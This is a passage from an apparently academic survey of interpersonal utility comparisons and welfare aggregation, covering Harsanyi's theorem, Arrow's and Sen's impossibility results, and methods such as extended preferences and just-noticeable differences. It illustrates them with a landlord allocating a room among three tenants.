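The workshop and the garden room tie when 2 = 1.5 + 0.45w, which makes w = 0.5/0.45, or about 1.11. The garden room and the nursery tie when 1.5 + 0.45w = 0.2 + w, which makes w = 1.3/0.55, or about 2.36. So the workshop wins if Lena's weight is below 1.11, the garden room wins between 1.11 and 2.36, and the nursery wins above 2.36.

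The library never has the highest total, whatever positive weight Tom gets. The 80–20 lottery over the garden room and the nursery gives each person more expected utility than the library does, so it has a higher total under any positive weights. The lottery's total is a weighted average of the totals for the garden room and the nursery, so at least one of those two must have a higher total than the library.

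Harsanyi's theorem thus determines the form of the landlord's rule, but she still has to choose the weights. The number w also has no meaning until we fix the scales. If we double every number in Lena's column, we have to halve Lena's weight to describe the same landlord, and the thresholds become 0.56 and 1.18.

Economists who evaluate policies often weight everyone equally by taking the planner's utility to be the population average. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) accepts that this is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but argues that the theorem guarantees equal weights only if the scales of the individual utilities already mean something. d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utility numbers makes no difference. That condition is attractive only if a utility of 1 means something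 comparable for Mara and for Lena. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also start from Harsanyi's theorem and need extra axioms to settle the weights. The weights might come from evidence about people or from a formula, but each approach has its own difficulties.

Harsanyi thought that someone who picks weights at least acts as if she were comparing people's utilities. A landlord who gives Mara and Tom equal weights and puts the garden room first behaves like someone who believes that one unit on Lena's scale matters between 1.11 and 2.36 times as much as one on Mara's. Harsanyi likened this to betting, since a consistent gambler acts as if he assigned probabilities to events, even when he has little evidence for any particular number. Others have argued that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, or that it lets us derive them. Gustafsson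 and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that it does neither. This seems right in the landlord's case, since the weight for Lena may reflect only that she pays more of the rent.

### A coin toss or a gift

Suppose Mara and Lena both want their house's only parking space and have equally good claims to it. The landlord is indifferent between giving it to Mara, with utilities (1, 0), and giving it to Lena, with utilities (0, 1). In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's similarly titled paper, Diamond (1967) used a case like this to argue that a fair lottery, such as a coin toss, can be better than a sure gift to either person.

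A weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both gifts. With equal weights, either gift has a total of 1, and so does the toss, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Other weights wouldn't help, because the toss's total is always the average of the two gifts' totals and so can't exceed both. Many people still think the landlord owes Lena a chance, though one can defend the indifference by pointing out that exactly one person gets the space in every case.

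Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the rules of rational choice under risk apply to social decisions as well as individual ones. According to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), he also argued that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but side with Diamond, and they work out what a group could use instead of a weighted sum.

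Epstein and Segal keep expected utility theory for individuals but replace the group's independence condition with two weaker ones. Both apply when the group is indifferent between p and q. First, the group must also be indifferent between a one-third chance of p with q otherwise and a two-thirds chance of p with q otherwise. Second, if some people prefer p while others prefer q, the group must prefer an even chance of the two to either one. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the group's preferences can be represented by a quadratic function that increases with each person's utility and has a higher value between any two combinations of utilities at which its value is equal.

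For two people with utilities of zero or more, u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ is such a function. A sure gift of the parking space scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the group tosses the coin, as Diamond wanted. If Lena's utility from the space is 1.2 instead of 1, giving it to her scores 1.2, but a toss scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.4. The group still tosses the coin, though half the time the space will go to the person who gains less by the group's own measure. That might worry Harsanyi, but it may be justified because the toss gives both people a chance.

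The group's behaviour after the toss is harder to defend. In the case with equal utilities, suppose the coin comes down in Mara's favour. The group now faces (1, 0) for certain, which scores 1, while another toss would score 1.25. If it applies the function again without considering the earlier toss, it will keep tossing and nobody will ever park. To stop, it must consider that Lena has already had her chance.

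Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, includes facts of that kind in the description of the outcome. "Mara gets the space after a fair toss" and "Mara gets it because the landlord likes her" are then different outcomes, which people may value differently. In his numerical example, a person's utility for a procedure that gives her a chance p of the good is the square root of p. A fair toss then gives each of two people a utility of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving the good to one of them for certain yields a total of 1. The toss is therefore better even when the group adds up utilities, as Harsanyi said it must. Karni also borrows a story from Mark Machina about a mother with two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of them. The odds are the same, but she may well prefer to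 let the children see the toss.

Karni's answer is good for groups whose members care about procedures. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a toss is fairer even if Mara and Lena care only about parking, because their utilities then include nothing about fairness for the landlord to add up. The answer should also be used with restraint, because independence rules nothing out if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever a group's choices violate it.

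### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi believed he had found a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better when it contains more total well-being. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". In his view, Harsanyi had shown only that one can write the group's preferences as a sum of certain numbers. Those numbers come from choices between lotteries, and no one had shown that they measure how well people's lives go. Weymark largely agreed.

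Suppose that well-being has its own measure and that everyone's lottery utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person would then prefer five units of well-being for certain to an even chance of ten or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this case to compare two outcomes for two people. In the first, each has five units, and in the second, one has ten and the other has none. Total well-being is ten in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the sum of the utilities is 2 × √5, or about 4.47, for the equal outcome and √10, or about 3.16, for the unequal one. A group that ranks outcomes by this sum can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, yet it prefers the equal outcome and so is not utilitarian. It is prioritarian, meaning that it gives a gain more weight the worse off the recipient is.

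Weymark pointed out that we don't have to represent preferences with numbers whose expected value ranks lotteries. If we squared all the utilities in the room table, the new numbers would still rank every use of the room as each person does, but the landlord's rule would become a weighted sum of their square roots. So the fact that her rule is a weighted sum of the original numbers can't have much moral significance.

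Even so, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life. If everyone's utility is the square root of well-being, the group must be as averse to unequal well-being as each person is to gambling with it. If people ought to be neutral about such gambles, the group must care only about total well-being. One could therefore complete Harsanyi's case by showing that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and concedes that it looks implausible at first. It implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have.

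Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether well-being has an independent measure. People could always say that one life was better than another, but she doubts that "well-being" referred to one precise quantity before the 1940s, when decision theory offered a way to measure it. Similarly, if we know only which of two boxes is bigger, "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume, although doubling the side length multiplies the volume by eight. Choosing either meaning isn't a mistake about the box. In the same way, Harsanyi could use lottery utilities to define "total well-being" and then ask whether utilitarianism, so understood, is true, and his dispute with Sen and Weymark would be about words.

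Her reply works if no other measure has a better claim to the name. Other measures include how many years in a given state of health are as good as one year in full health, and the number of just-noticeable differences in pleasure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that most of these rely on contestable assumptions, such as that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Someone who thinks that one of them captures what well-being is can still press Sen's objection. Greaves defends Harsanyi well against the charge of confusing two quantities, but she gives less reason to think that a prioritarian, who could choose a different scale, is wrong.

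Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen an independent measure of well-being and try to show that lottery utility must agree with it. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. If one unit of well-being moves from Mara to Lena, the total doesn't change, so the utilitarian is indifferent. But by Harsanyi's theorem her ranking also comes from a weighted sum of lottery utilities, so Lena's gain in that sum must equal Mara's loss. This holds whatever their starting levels, so each extra unit of well-being must always add the same amount to the sum. Lottery utility is then well-being with a different zero and unit. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's premises must therefore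 rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

Much depends on whether the utilitarian can extend her ranking in this way, and she can't when utility is the square root of well-being. She is indifferent between giving two people five units of well-being each and giving all ten to either one, but no positive weights on the square roots produce that indifference. Sen could say that real people are cautious about risk in just this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin offer their result as an answer to his criticism, not as an independent argument for utilitarianism. They also acknowledge that the weights may still differ from person to person, whereas a classical utilitarian counts a unit of Mara's well-being exactly as much as a unit of Lena's.

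## Which aggregation rules need which comparisons

The landlord who adds up weighted utilities can't choose sensible weights until she knows how Lena's scale relates to Mara's. Other rules for combining preferences require different information about how people's scales relate, and a few require none. We can find out what a rule requires by putting people's utilities on different scales and checking whether the result changes.

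### The scale-change test

Suppose a group knows nothing that links one person's utility scale to another's. Lena's numbers would then represent her preferences just as well if they were all tripled. If tripling them changes the group's choice, that choice depended on information the group doesn't have. A rule may therefore use only information that stays the same under every permitted change of scales.

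One rule picks the option with the largest sum of utilities. Another, maximin, picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. A third, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, picks the option with the largest product of people's gains over "nothing". All three apply here only to definite uses of the room, so the library is available again.

| Rule | Numbers as they stand | Lena's numbers × 3 | Lena's numbers + 1 |
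|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Workshop | Nursery | Workshop |
| Maximin | Library | Garden room | Workshop |
| Largest product of gains | Garden room | Garden room | Garden room |

Tripling Lena's numbers raises the nursery's sum from 1.2 to 3.2, while the workshop's stays at 2. It also raises her utility for the garden room to 1.35, so the lowest utility there is now Tom's 0.6, which is higher than the library's lowest, 0.5. The products all triple, so the garden room's is still higher than the library's (0.729 to 0.4125, compared with 0.243 to 0.1375 before).

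Adding 1 to all of Lena's numbers raises every sum by 1 and leaves every gain unchanged, so it affects only maximin. The ranking by sum therefore depends on how people's units compare but not on how their zeros compare, while maximin depends on both.

A rule that fails the test may still be a good rule for a group that knows more about how its members' utilities compare. If we had evidence that one unit means the same for Mara and Lena, we could not triple Lena's numbers alone. In general, a permitted change replaces each person's utility Uᵢ with φᵢ(Uᵢ), where φᵢ is an increasing function, and the group's ranking must stay the same. Fewer changes are permitted when the group knows more.

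Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so the landlord could offset the tripling by adjusting Lena's weight. But a general rule has to work for any group from the utilities alone, and there is no way to tell from the utilities whether Lena's numbers are large because she cares more or because someone rescaled them.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Majority voting on each pair of options requires no interpersonal comparisons, but it doesn't always rank the options consistently. In the room example, it selects the workshop, which both Mara and Tom rank first. Suppose instead that Mara prefers the workshop to the garden room and the garden room to the nursery. Tom's order is garden room, nursery, workshop, and Lena's is nursery, workshop, garden room. Two people then prefer the workshop to the garden room, two prefer the garden room to the nursery, and two prefer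 the nursery to the workshop, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. In terms of utilities, as Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, presents the theorem, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- Unlimited domain: the rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of individual utilities.
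- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- Ordinal non-comparability: the group's ranking stays the same if each person's utilities are rewritten by any increasing function, which may differ from person to person.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's ranking always determines the group's.

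Arrow allowed only individual rankings. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities, which include the extra information we get from people's choices between lotteries. A cardinal utility scale is fixed except for its zero and its positive unit, and Sen's result holds as long as each person's zero and unit can be changed separately.

Independence makes the extra information useless. When the group ranks the garden room against the nursery, it may use only two numbers for each person. Tom's are 0.6 and 0.2. If we multiply his scale by 2.5 and subtract 0.5, they become 1 and 0. Similar changes turn Mara's 0.9 and 0 into 1 and 0, and Lena's 0.45 and 1 into 0 and 1. We could also have turned Tom's into 0.001 and 0. Rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the group learns only who prefers which room. To see how strong a preference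 is, it would need to measure the gap against a third option, which independence doesn't allow. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use this argument to show that cardinal utilities without comparison are no more useful here than rankings.

We can also see how a dictator emerges if we leave Tom out. Suppose that options which give everyone the same utilities count as equally good. With independence and unlimited domain, the group's ranking then depends only on the utility numbers. By rewriting Mara's and Lena's scales, we can turn any pair of options on which they disagree into any other such pair. The rule must therefore settle all their disagreements the same way, always for Mara, always for Lena or always as a tie.

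Disagreements between Mara and Lena can't always end in a tie, because that would break transitivity, as it did for the Pareto extension procedure. So either Mara wins every disagreement or Lena does. With more people, the proof takes more steps.

### What comparable levels and differences allow

Between 1970 and 1980, Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers, Kevin Roberts and others worked out which rules become possible when the group can make more comparisons of utility. The table lists some of the main results, following Blackorby and Bossert's survey. The results use the same assumptions about independence, domain and ties as the argument above. In the formulas, a is positive, and a subscript i marks a number that can differ between people.

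| What the group can compare between people | Permitted change | Further conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ordinal utility | Any increasing function for each person | Weak Pareto, continuity | Dictatorship |
| Nothing, cardinal utility | aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ | Weak Pareto, continuity | Dictatorship |
| Levels | One increasing function for all | Anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity | Ranking by one fixed position, such as the worst-off (maximin) |
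| Levels | One increasing function for all | Anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability | Leximin |
| Differences | aUᵢ + bᵢ | Anonymity, weak Pareto | The sum |
| Levels and differences | aUᵢ + b | Anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability | The sum |

Anonymity again means that swapping people's utilities doesn't change the ranking. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking. Separability means that people whose utilities are the same in both options don't affect how the two options rank. The results that use separability need at least three people. Minimal equity requires at least one case in which a better-off person loses, a worse-off person gains, the two keep their order, no one else is affected, and the result is at least as good as before.

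When the group can compare levels, it can identify the worst-off person. Replacing all the room utilities with their square roots doesn't change who that is, so maximin still picks the library. But the room with the largest sum changes from the workshop (2) to the garden room (about 2.39), so adding utilities requires more than comparing levels.

The conditions in the table's third row permit rules that rank options by the utility of the worst-off person alone, the middle person alone, or the best-off person alone. To choose maximin, the group therefore needs a moral reason for putting the worst-off first. Maximin also counts the workshop and the empty room as equally good, because the lowest utility is 0 in both. Strong Pareto excludes this tie, because the workshop is a Pareto improvement on the empty room.

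Leximin fixes this by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, then the third-worst-off, and so on. The workshop's utilities, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1 and 1, so leximin ranks it above both the empty room, with 0, 0 and 0, and the nursery, with 0, 0.2 and 1.

Leximin, however, is not continuous. If Mara's utility for the nursery rose from 0 to 0.001, leximin would rank the nursery above the workshop, even though Tom gets 0.2 from the nursery and 1 from the workshop. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report a common complaint that, under both maximin and leximin, the slightest gain for the worst-off outweighs potentially enormous losses for everyone else.

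Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that the sum needs only a common unit. The zeros can differ, because a change from one option to another is an improvement whenever the gains add up to more than the losses. Less obviously, the sum is the only rule left, as the store and the nursery, which both total 1.2, illustrate. Suppose the table's numbers now have a common unit. Anonymity lets us rearrange each list of utilities, and free zeros let us subtract the same number from a given position in both lists.

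| Step | Store | Nursery |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 1 |
| Subtract 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Sort from lowest to highest | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Subtract 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |

No step changes how the two options compare, and they end up identical, so the group must find them equally good. The same steps show that any two options with equal totals are equally good. If the totals differ, replace each option with an equal split of its own total, which is just as good. Everyone gets more from the split of the larger total, so weak Pareto ranks that split higher, and therefore the original option with the larger total is also better.

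Much of the apparent strength of this argument for adding utilities comes from the assumption that we can't compare people's utility levels. A group that doesn't know who is worse off can hardly give that person priority. Someone who thinks levels matter will object that we shouldn't ignore this information when we have it.

Allowing both kinds of comparison leaves both the sum and leximin possible. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that under anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability, the group must either use leximin or prefer whichever option has the larger sum. In the second case, it may still break ties between equal sums in various ways. Requiring continuity as well rules out leximin.

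People who agree completely about how well off everyone is can still choose different rooms if they use different aggregation rules. Suppose, as before, that a utility of u on Lena's scale equals 1.5u − 0.6 on Mara's. On Mara's scale, Lena then gets −0.6 from the workshop, 0.9 from the nursery, 0.075 from the garden room and 0.225 from the library. If Tom's scale matches Mara's, the garden room has the largest sum, 1.575, but maximin and leximin choose the library.

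If we give up separability, one compromise is to add utilities with weights that depend on people's positions, say 3 for the worst-off, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best-off. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the general family weighted rank utilitarianism. It needs comparisons of levels to determine who is in which position, and comparisons of differences to add the weighted utilities.

The prioritarian rule that adds square roots of well-being keeps separability, but it also needs a meaningful zero. If we apply it to the room table as though the numbers measured well-being, it chooses the garden room. If we first add 10 to everyone's numbers, it chooses the workshop. Adding 10 preserves every comparison of levels and differences, so those comparisons aren't enough to determine what the rule chooses.

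### Whether social choice needs comparisons at all

Arrow originally took his theorem to show that satisfactory social choice requires interpersonal comparisons, and Sen's work in 1970 reinforced this view. Baccelli argues that this claim is false if it means that every acceptable rule must compare people's welfare, but that it holds on a broader reading. The usual counterexamples to the narrow reading are rules that drop Arrow's independence condition instead of comparing welfare.

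One such rule is the Borda count. For each person, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the points are then added up across people. With half a point for each tie, the garden room gets 4 points from Mara, 4 from Tom and 3 from Lena. It wins with 11, ahead of the workshop with 10.5. The method uses only rankings, so no change of scales affects it.

But suppose Lena comes to detest the store and ranks it last, below the workshop and the empty room. The workshop gains a point and wins with 11.5. This violates independence, because nobody has changed how they rank the workshop against the garden room.

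Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them, also violates independence. It still chooses the workshop after we triple Lena's numbers, because the rescaling cancels the tripling.

On Baccelli's broad reading, social choice requires comparisons of either welfare or some other information about individuals. The Borda count treats a step of one rank as equally important for everyone. Lena's step from the store to the garden room is worth 0.05 on her own scale and her step from the library to the nursery is worth 0.45, but each counts for one point. Relative utilitarianism compares how far each person has moved from their worst option towards their best. That comparison can't be made from two options alone, unless they are the person's best and worst. Baccelli concludes that dropping independence allows comparisons that the condition had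 ruled out. Arrow noticed in the 1960s that "irrelevant" options might be useful for making such comparisons.

Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond considered a similar claim in 2004. They granted that social choice requires comparing something, but doubted that this was very profound, since even choosing a dictator does. Baccelli replies that non-dictatorship already excludes comparisons of mere names, and that with those set aside, the claim identifies what different escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. This reply seems fair, though the broad claim is much weaker than the old one and holds only if the rule must handle a wide enough range of preferences. Majority voting, for example, compares neither welfare nor ranks, yet it works well in groups whose majority preferences never form a cycle.

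Baccelli also argues that we can keep both independence and non-comparability, contrary to the common view. Suppose each person's utility has a natural zero and is always positive, but its unit is arbitrary. The group can then rank options by the product of everyone's utilities. Tripling Lena's utilities triples every product, so the ranking doesn't change, and each person's unit can be set separately. The rule also satisfies independence, because the ranking of two options doesn't depend on any third option, and it has no dictator.

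In the room example, the empty room is the zero only because we chose to measure gains from it. The product rule there depends on a third option, so it gives up independence.

We still need to ask whether the thing compared matters morally. d'Aspremont and Gevers test the Borda count by using it to divide a cake among three selfish people with equal claims to it. Suppose the only options give Mara 10%, 20% or 30%, and Tom and Lena share the rest equally. The 10% option gets 4 points, 2 each from Tom and Lena, while the 20% option gets 3 and the 30% option gets 2. So the Borda count gives Mara the smallest slice, as does majority voting. d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the Borda count may be a decent political procedure but is hopeless for judging whether an outcome is fair.

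Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, goes further and denies that voting rules contain comparisons. He thinks comparisons are between people's utilities, and that we should use them to judge how often each voting rule selects the option with the largest total utility. He argues that we can do this fairly without knowing the correct comparison, provided we make the same one for every rule. In his earlier models, the option with the largest total utility won more often under strategic voting than under sincere voting, because options with broad support tended to attract more strategic votes.

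Lehtinen and Baccelli are partly addressing different questions. Baccelli asks what information a rule uses, and the Borda count uses ranks, whether or not we call that a comparison. Lehtinen asks how good the results are, and he judges every rule using the same comparison. That doesn't make the comparison correct, and a different one could change which voting rule does best. Lehtinen also takes it as obvious that preference intensities matter and that the option with the largest total is best, which someone who favours maximin would deny.

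## Evidence for comparing one person's utility with another's

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued that nothing we can see or measure shows whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. If he was right, the landlord cannot learn by observation how a step on Lena's scale compares with a step on Mara's.

Robbins (1932) attacked an argument that, by his account, most English economists took for granted: the more income people have, the less they value another pound, so a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total utility, provided that production didn't suffer. Robbins replied that even if each person values further pounds less as her own income grows, the rich person might still get more out of every pound than the poor one.

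If we disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another, we can ask him, or offer him both and watch. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't settle it, because each may claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins remarked that testing their blood would test blood, not satisfaction. Western democracies assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances get similar satisfaction from similar incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one, we could call his view hateful, but we couldn't prove him wrong. Robbins was happy to treat people as equals on moral grounds or for convenience, and denied only that science supports the practice.

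Scarantino writes in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that the first reviews were largely negative. But Kaldor and Hicks had both belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, and with their compensation tests of 1939 they tried to do without the comparisons he had criticised. Robbins himself played down the dispute in a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), calling its practical implications "very slender".

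### Meaningless, unknowable or a value judgement

Robbins's argument can be read in three ways. The first is that comparisons are meaningless, so the landlord can't be right or wrong about them. Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". The second is that Lena's gain really is larger or smaller than Mara's, but we can't find out which. The third is that a comparison is a value judgement about how much each person's interests should count. Robbins's text supports more than one of these readings, since he writes both that we have no means of testing such claims and that they are "essentially normative".

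What the landlord should do depends on which view is right. If there is a fact about how two people's utilities compare, but we can't observe it directly, she should look for indirect evidence and act on her best estimate, as she would with an uncertain probability. If she is making a value judgement, she owes her tenants a moral argument. If comparisons are meaningless, she should use a rule that doesn't need them.

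In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) says that evidence determines a claim if it implies the claim, and leaves it underdetermined if it fits both the claim and some incompatible rival. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes either one correct. List argues that even the strongest evidence leaves interpersonal comparisons underdetermined, but that they are still possible. He compares them with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible schemes of translation could fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, yet people translate all the time, because long-standing conventions settle what the evidence leaves open. Comparisons of utility could work similarly if we assumed a fixed link between utility and some observable sign of it, or gave certain states the same moral significance for everyone.

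Robbins's visitor could propose a different convention, but if members of two castes behave alike in the same circumstances, his tenfold difference explains nothing we observe. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) reports that Harsanyi defended the assumption of similarity as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available. This doesn't prove the assumption, but we accept many claims about unobservable things on the same basis. The argument answers the visitor fairly well but helps less with Mara and Lena, who want different things and may differ in other ways too.

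### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi's own method allows for such differences. If everyone had the same utility function, Lena could work out what Mara gets from a workshop by asking what she would get from one herself. Tastes differ, but Harsanyi assumed that heredity, education and experience explain the differences. Let A stand for a person's resources and circumstances, and Rᵢ for a list of the psychological characteristics that shape person i's tastes. Then

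Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

The function V is the same for everyone, because it expresses general psychological laws and Rᵢ contains everything that makes person i different. Harsanyi called V an extended utility function. Extended preferences are preferences over combinations of a situation and a set of characteristics, such as having a nursery and being like Lena.

We can use them to find a weight. Ask an observer to choose between the nursery and the workshop for the whole household, on the understanding that she will then live either as Lena, with all of Lena's tastes, or as Mara, with all of Mara's. Let q be her chance of becoming Lena. The nursery gives Lena 1 and Mara 0, while the workshop gives Mara 1 and Lena 0. If w is Lena's weight when Mara's is 1, the observer is indifferent when

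q × w = (1 − q) × 1

An observer who is indifferent at q = 0.4 gives Lena a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. That lies between the thresholds of 1.11 and 2.36, so the garden room wins.

Harsanyi admitted that our estimates of V are poor, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but he replied to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also described a case where the method might fail. Some people claim to get great joy from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, however hard he tries to understand it. He may have no way of telling whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

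A deeper problem arises if observers disagree. Suppose Tom is indifferent at q = 0.4, but Lena, answering the same question, is indifferent at q = 0.25. Her answer implies a weight of 3 and selects the nursery. Defenders of the method have argued that observers must agree once the description of a life includes everything that causes a person's preferences, because nothing is then left to make them differ. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. When Tom considers life as Lena, her upbringing is part of what he is thinking about, but his own upbringing still causes his preference and may lead him to value her kind of life less than she does.

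Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find extended preferences easier to make sense of than many critics do, but doubt that they can be used to defend the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. They object that a theory based on extended preferences either conflicts with the ordinary preference-satisfaction view, yields too few comparisons between people, or requires arbitrary and unattractive commitments, depending on how one develops it.

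A problem arises when observers disagree, as when Tom says 1.5 and Lena says 3. We could accept only the comparisons on which all observers agree, but then one eccentric observer can remove most of them. Relying on Tom's answers alone would be arbitrary. Combining everyone's extended preferences into one ranking is itself a problem of preference aggregation, and Arrow's theorem causes difficulties there too.

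An observer may also answer for the wrong reasons. Matthew Adler, whose account Gandjour discusses, imagines five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. One of them is strictly impartial and doesn't care whether she is the poorest or the richest, since somebody has to occupy each place. Her indifference doesn't show that the two are equally well off. Adler also points out that someone born in 1980 can't coherently imagine being born in the first century BC while remaining herself. He therefore asks the observer to rank outcomes out of unreserved sympathy for the other person, without pretending to become that person. This avoids both problems, but Gandjour objects that it still yields only a ranking, which isn't enough for adding utilities.

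Most people are better placed to compare their own lives at different ages. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that someone can sensibly say she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager, although her tastes and character have changed. People who save money expect it to do more for their future selves than for their present ones, and a depressed person considering treatment has to compare quite different minds. If all comparisons across different minds were meaningless, these would be too. Pivato suggests that people might compare themselves accurately with others who are psychologically close to them, and that we could link many such comparisons into longer chains. But Lena remembers being a teenager and has never been Mara, so the argument is better evidence that comparisons across minds make sense than that Lena can compare herself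 with Mara.

### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, the smallest increase a person can notice. He took it as an axiom that these increases are equal for everyone. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect a just-noticeable difference. For example, someone who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee may not be able to tell 2 spoons from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, and yet prefer 2 to 1.9.

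To use this method, the landlord could fit out the empty room little by little and record each point at which a tenant can tell that it has improved. Suppose Lena notices 40 steps between an empty room and her finished nursery, while Mara and Tom each notice 10 between an empty room and the workshop. If the steps are evenly spaced on the 0-to-1 scales, one step is 1/40 = 0.025 for Lena and 1/10 = 0.1 for the others. Counting every step equally gives Lena a weight of 4 to their 1. The nursery then has a total of 0.2 + 4 = 4.2, compared with 3.3 for the garden room and 2 for the workshop. (The steps might not be evenly spaced. The library has a utility of 0.55 on Lena's lottery scale, but it could be 30 noticeable steps above the empty room.)

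In 1975, Yew-Kwang Ng argued for counting the steps equally. His main premise is that society should favour a change if at least half the people notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. Suppose that, in a group of four, Mara and Tom gain slightly more than one noticeable step, while Lena and Otto lose slightly less than one. By the premise, the change is an improvement. If the gains are instead slightly less than one step and the losses slightly more, the change is for the worse, because if it were reversed, half the people would notice an improvement and nobody would notice a loss. So if social welfare varies continuously with each person's utility, gains and losses of exactly one step must leave it unchanged.

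In a second change of this kind, Mara and Lena each gain a step and Tom and Otto each lose one. After both changes, Tom and Lena are back where they started, Mara has gained two steps and Otto has lost two. Neither change altered social welfare, so moving two steps from Otto to Mara doesn't alter it either. The same argument works for any two people, so everyone's noticeable steps must count equally.

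Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, derive a similar rule from a weak condition on society's preferences. Each person's weight is the inverse of the smallest utility difference they can notice, as in the calculation for Lena. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), they claim that ordinary consumer choices provide all the information needed to find these weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, by contrast, holds that choice data can never identify the intensity of preferences, because we can always rescale a person's utility without changing any of their choices.

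Rescaling a person's utility can't be detected from their choices if they choose consistently however small the difference between options. Argenziano and Gilboa instead assume that some differences are too small to notice, and use the point at which this happens. The extra information comes from giving up transitivity, one of the four conditions behind the utilities in the room table, because the coffee drinker is indifferent at each small step but not between the first cup and the last.

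We could therefore observe the number of steps, at least roughly. But a step may not matter equally to everyone. A trained taster may detect 40 grades between a poor wine and a good one and lose very little by drinking the poor one, while a patient may distinguish only 10 grades between agony and comfort. Counting steps would give the taster's better wine four times the weight of the patient's relief. Defenders can reply that we should count steps in overall well-being, not in the taste of wine. But people may also differ in how finely they notice changes in their own well-being, and someone who notices few steps may have large ones. Ng's premise doesn't settle whether steps matter equally, because it already implies that any noticeable gain is more important than an unnoticed loss, whoever has it.

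### Satisfaction surveys

The landlord could also ask her tenants how satisfied they are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose Lena answers 5 after a year with the workshop and 7 after a year with the nursery, while Mara answers 6 with the nursery and 7 with the workshop. Moving from the worst option to the best raises Lena's answer by two points and Mara's by one, which gives Lena a weight of 2.

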